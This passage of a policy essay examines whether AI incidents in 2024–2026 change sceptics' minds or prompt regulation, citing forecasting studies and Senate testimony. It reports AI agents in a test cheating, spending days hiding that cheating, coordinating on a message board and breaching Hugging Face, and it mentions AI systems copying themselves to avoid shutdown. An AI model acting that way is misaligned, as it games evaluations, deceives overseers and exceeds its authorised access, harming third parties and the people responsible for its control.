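In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the writer Michael Lind (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a panic, and that panic produces bad regulation. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, so he thinks governments should deal with each harm through existing law, modified where necessary. He cites in support Trump, who wrote on September 19 that the existing criminal and civil justice system could catch bad uses of AI. He also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and said that there was no AI exemption from current laws. But Khan also wanted new measures, so she agrees with Lind less than he suggests.

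His approach describes fairly well how legislators responded to the deaths and deepfakes of 2024 to 2026, with narrow rules for particular uses. It fits the Hugging Face breach badly, because the agents were taking a test and had no customer or sector. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's law on access to computers. The group wants a court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Liu that existing laws may apply but would leave the courts with "a lot of confusing case law". Many criminal laws require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

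Other sceptics dismissed the breach itself. After Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted about it on the social network Bluesky, some users called it a marketing stunt. Others said that AI systems have no intentions, or that this one had merely copied stories about hackers. These replies are anecdotal, but they show that people can read about a well-documented incident without changing their minds.

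The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with what the agents did. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, and it made little difference to the company whether they had intentions in the human sense.

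*The Lemoine Effect* offers one explanation for such dismissals. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person warns too early, others rightly dismiss the warning, and by the time the danger is real they have learned to ignore the subject. If this is right, a series of small incidents could make a later disaster less persuasive.

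### Forecasts

Few forecasters have quantified the effect of an AI disaster, and most existing estimates concern beliefs or survival rather than laws. In 2022, a MIRI researcher gave rough estimates for an event in which people widely blamed AI for great destruction. The event had to be about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which implies at least roughly 300 deaths. The researcher put the chance of such an event ever happening at 12%. If one happened in 2023, the researcher estimated an 85% chance that it would have no major effect on humanity's prospects, a 12% chance that it would make them much worse, and a 3% chance that it would make them much better.

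The researcher called these figures unreliable. They also don't measure government action, since a country could license every frontier model and the researcher might still see no major effect. One reason for expecting harm was that strict rules might slow careful developers more than reckless ones.

One reader's prediction market, mentioned in the comments on Soares's post, gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Another comment suggested perhaps a 10% chance that governments could be brought to behave sensibly about advanced AI, especially after warning shots. Both figures are informal guesses, and the first is about researchers rather than governments.

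A more careful study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tested what would change sceptics' minds. In April and May 2023, researchers brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%. An escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised their estimate only to 0.25%. Evidence that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down would have raised it to 1%.

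A disaster might still persuade sceptics, although this result looks like strong evidence that it would not. The sceptics in the study may have expected governments to respond so firmly to 100,000 deaths that a worse catastrophe became less likely. The study also had very few participants, and its sceptics were unusually practised at resisting dramatic evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes forecasters' estimates of the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The institute surveyed them between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, so the forecasters answered without the most important evidence on the question.

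### What 2026 did to each position

The June controls weakened the claim that governments will act only after a disaster. They support the August writer's conclusion that no disaster is needed, but not the writer's reasoning, because officials worried about hackers, banks and government networks and gave little sign of fearing for their own lives.

An adequate response to a warning shot looks less likely than it did in the spring. Congress passed nothing after the Hugging Face breach, even though the blame was clear and bills were ready. The breach barely disturbed daily life, and part of the backlash was against safeguards. This is roughly what one would have predicted from the eight criteria. OpenAI's voluntary pauses are the main evidence to the contrary, but they were short.

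Elmore's view also gained support. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who already feared that models would deceive their developers, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." People who already thought AI danger was hype saw the incidents as marketing. Senator Josh Hawley, who had sponsored a testing bill the year before, used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into the breach (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). But being prepared did not lead people to agree on a remedy. Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, understood very well what had happened and wanted more open models.

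The record partly supports Soares. Congress behaved much as he would have expected, but the executive branch stopped a product within days of learning of a flaw, faster than his account of COVID-19 suggests. The controls soon ended, though, so the episode does not show that officials would keep restrictions in place.

Sceptics can no longer dismiss an AI agent escaping its developer's control as science fiction. Washington still followed the policy they preferred, relying on existing export, consumer and criminal law and passing no new statute on frontier models. It is not known whether that policy could hold after a disaster. The senators who warned about China were discussing a breach that had injured nobody. After thousands of American deaths, they might care less about the race with China, or more if a rival had caused the deaths.
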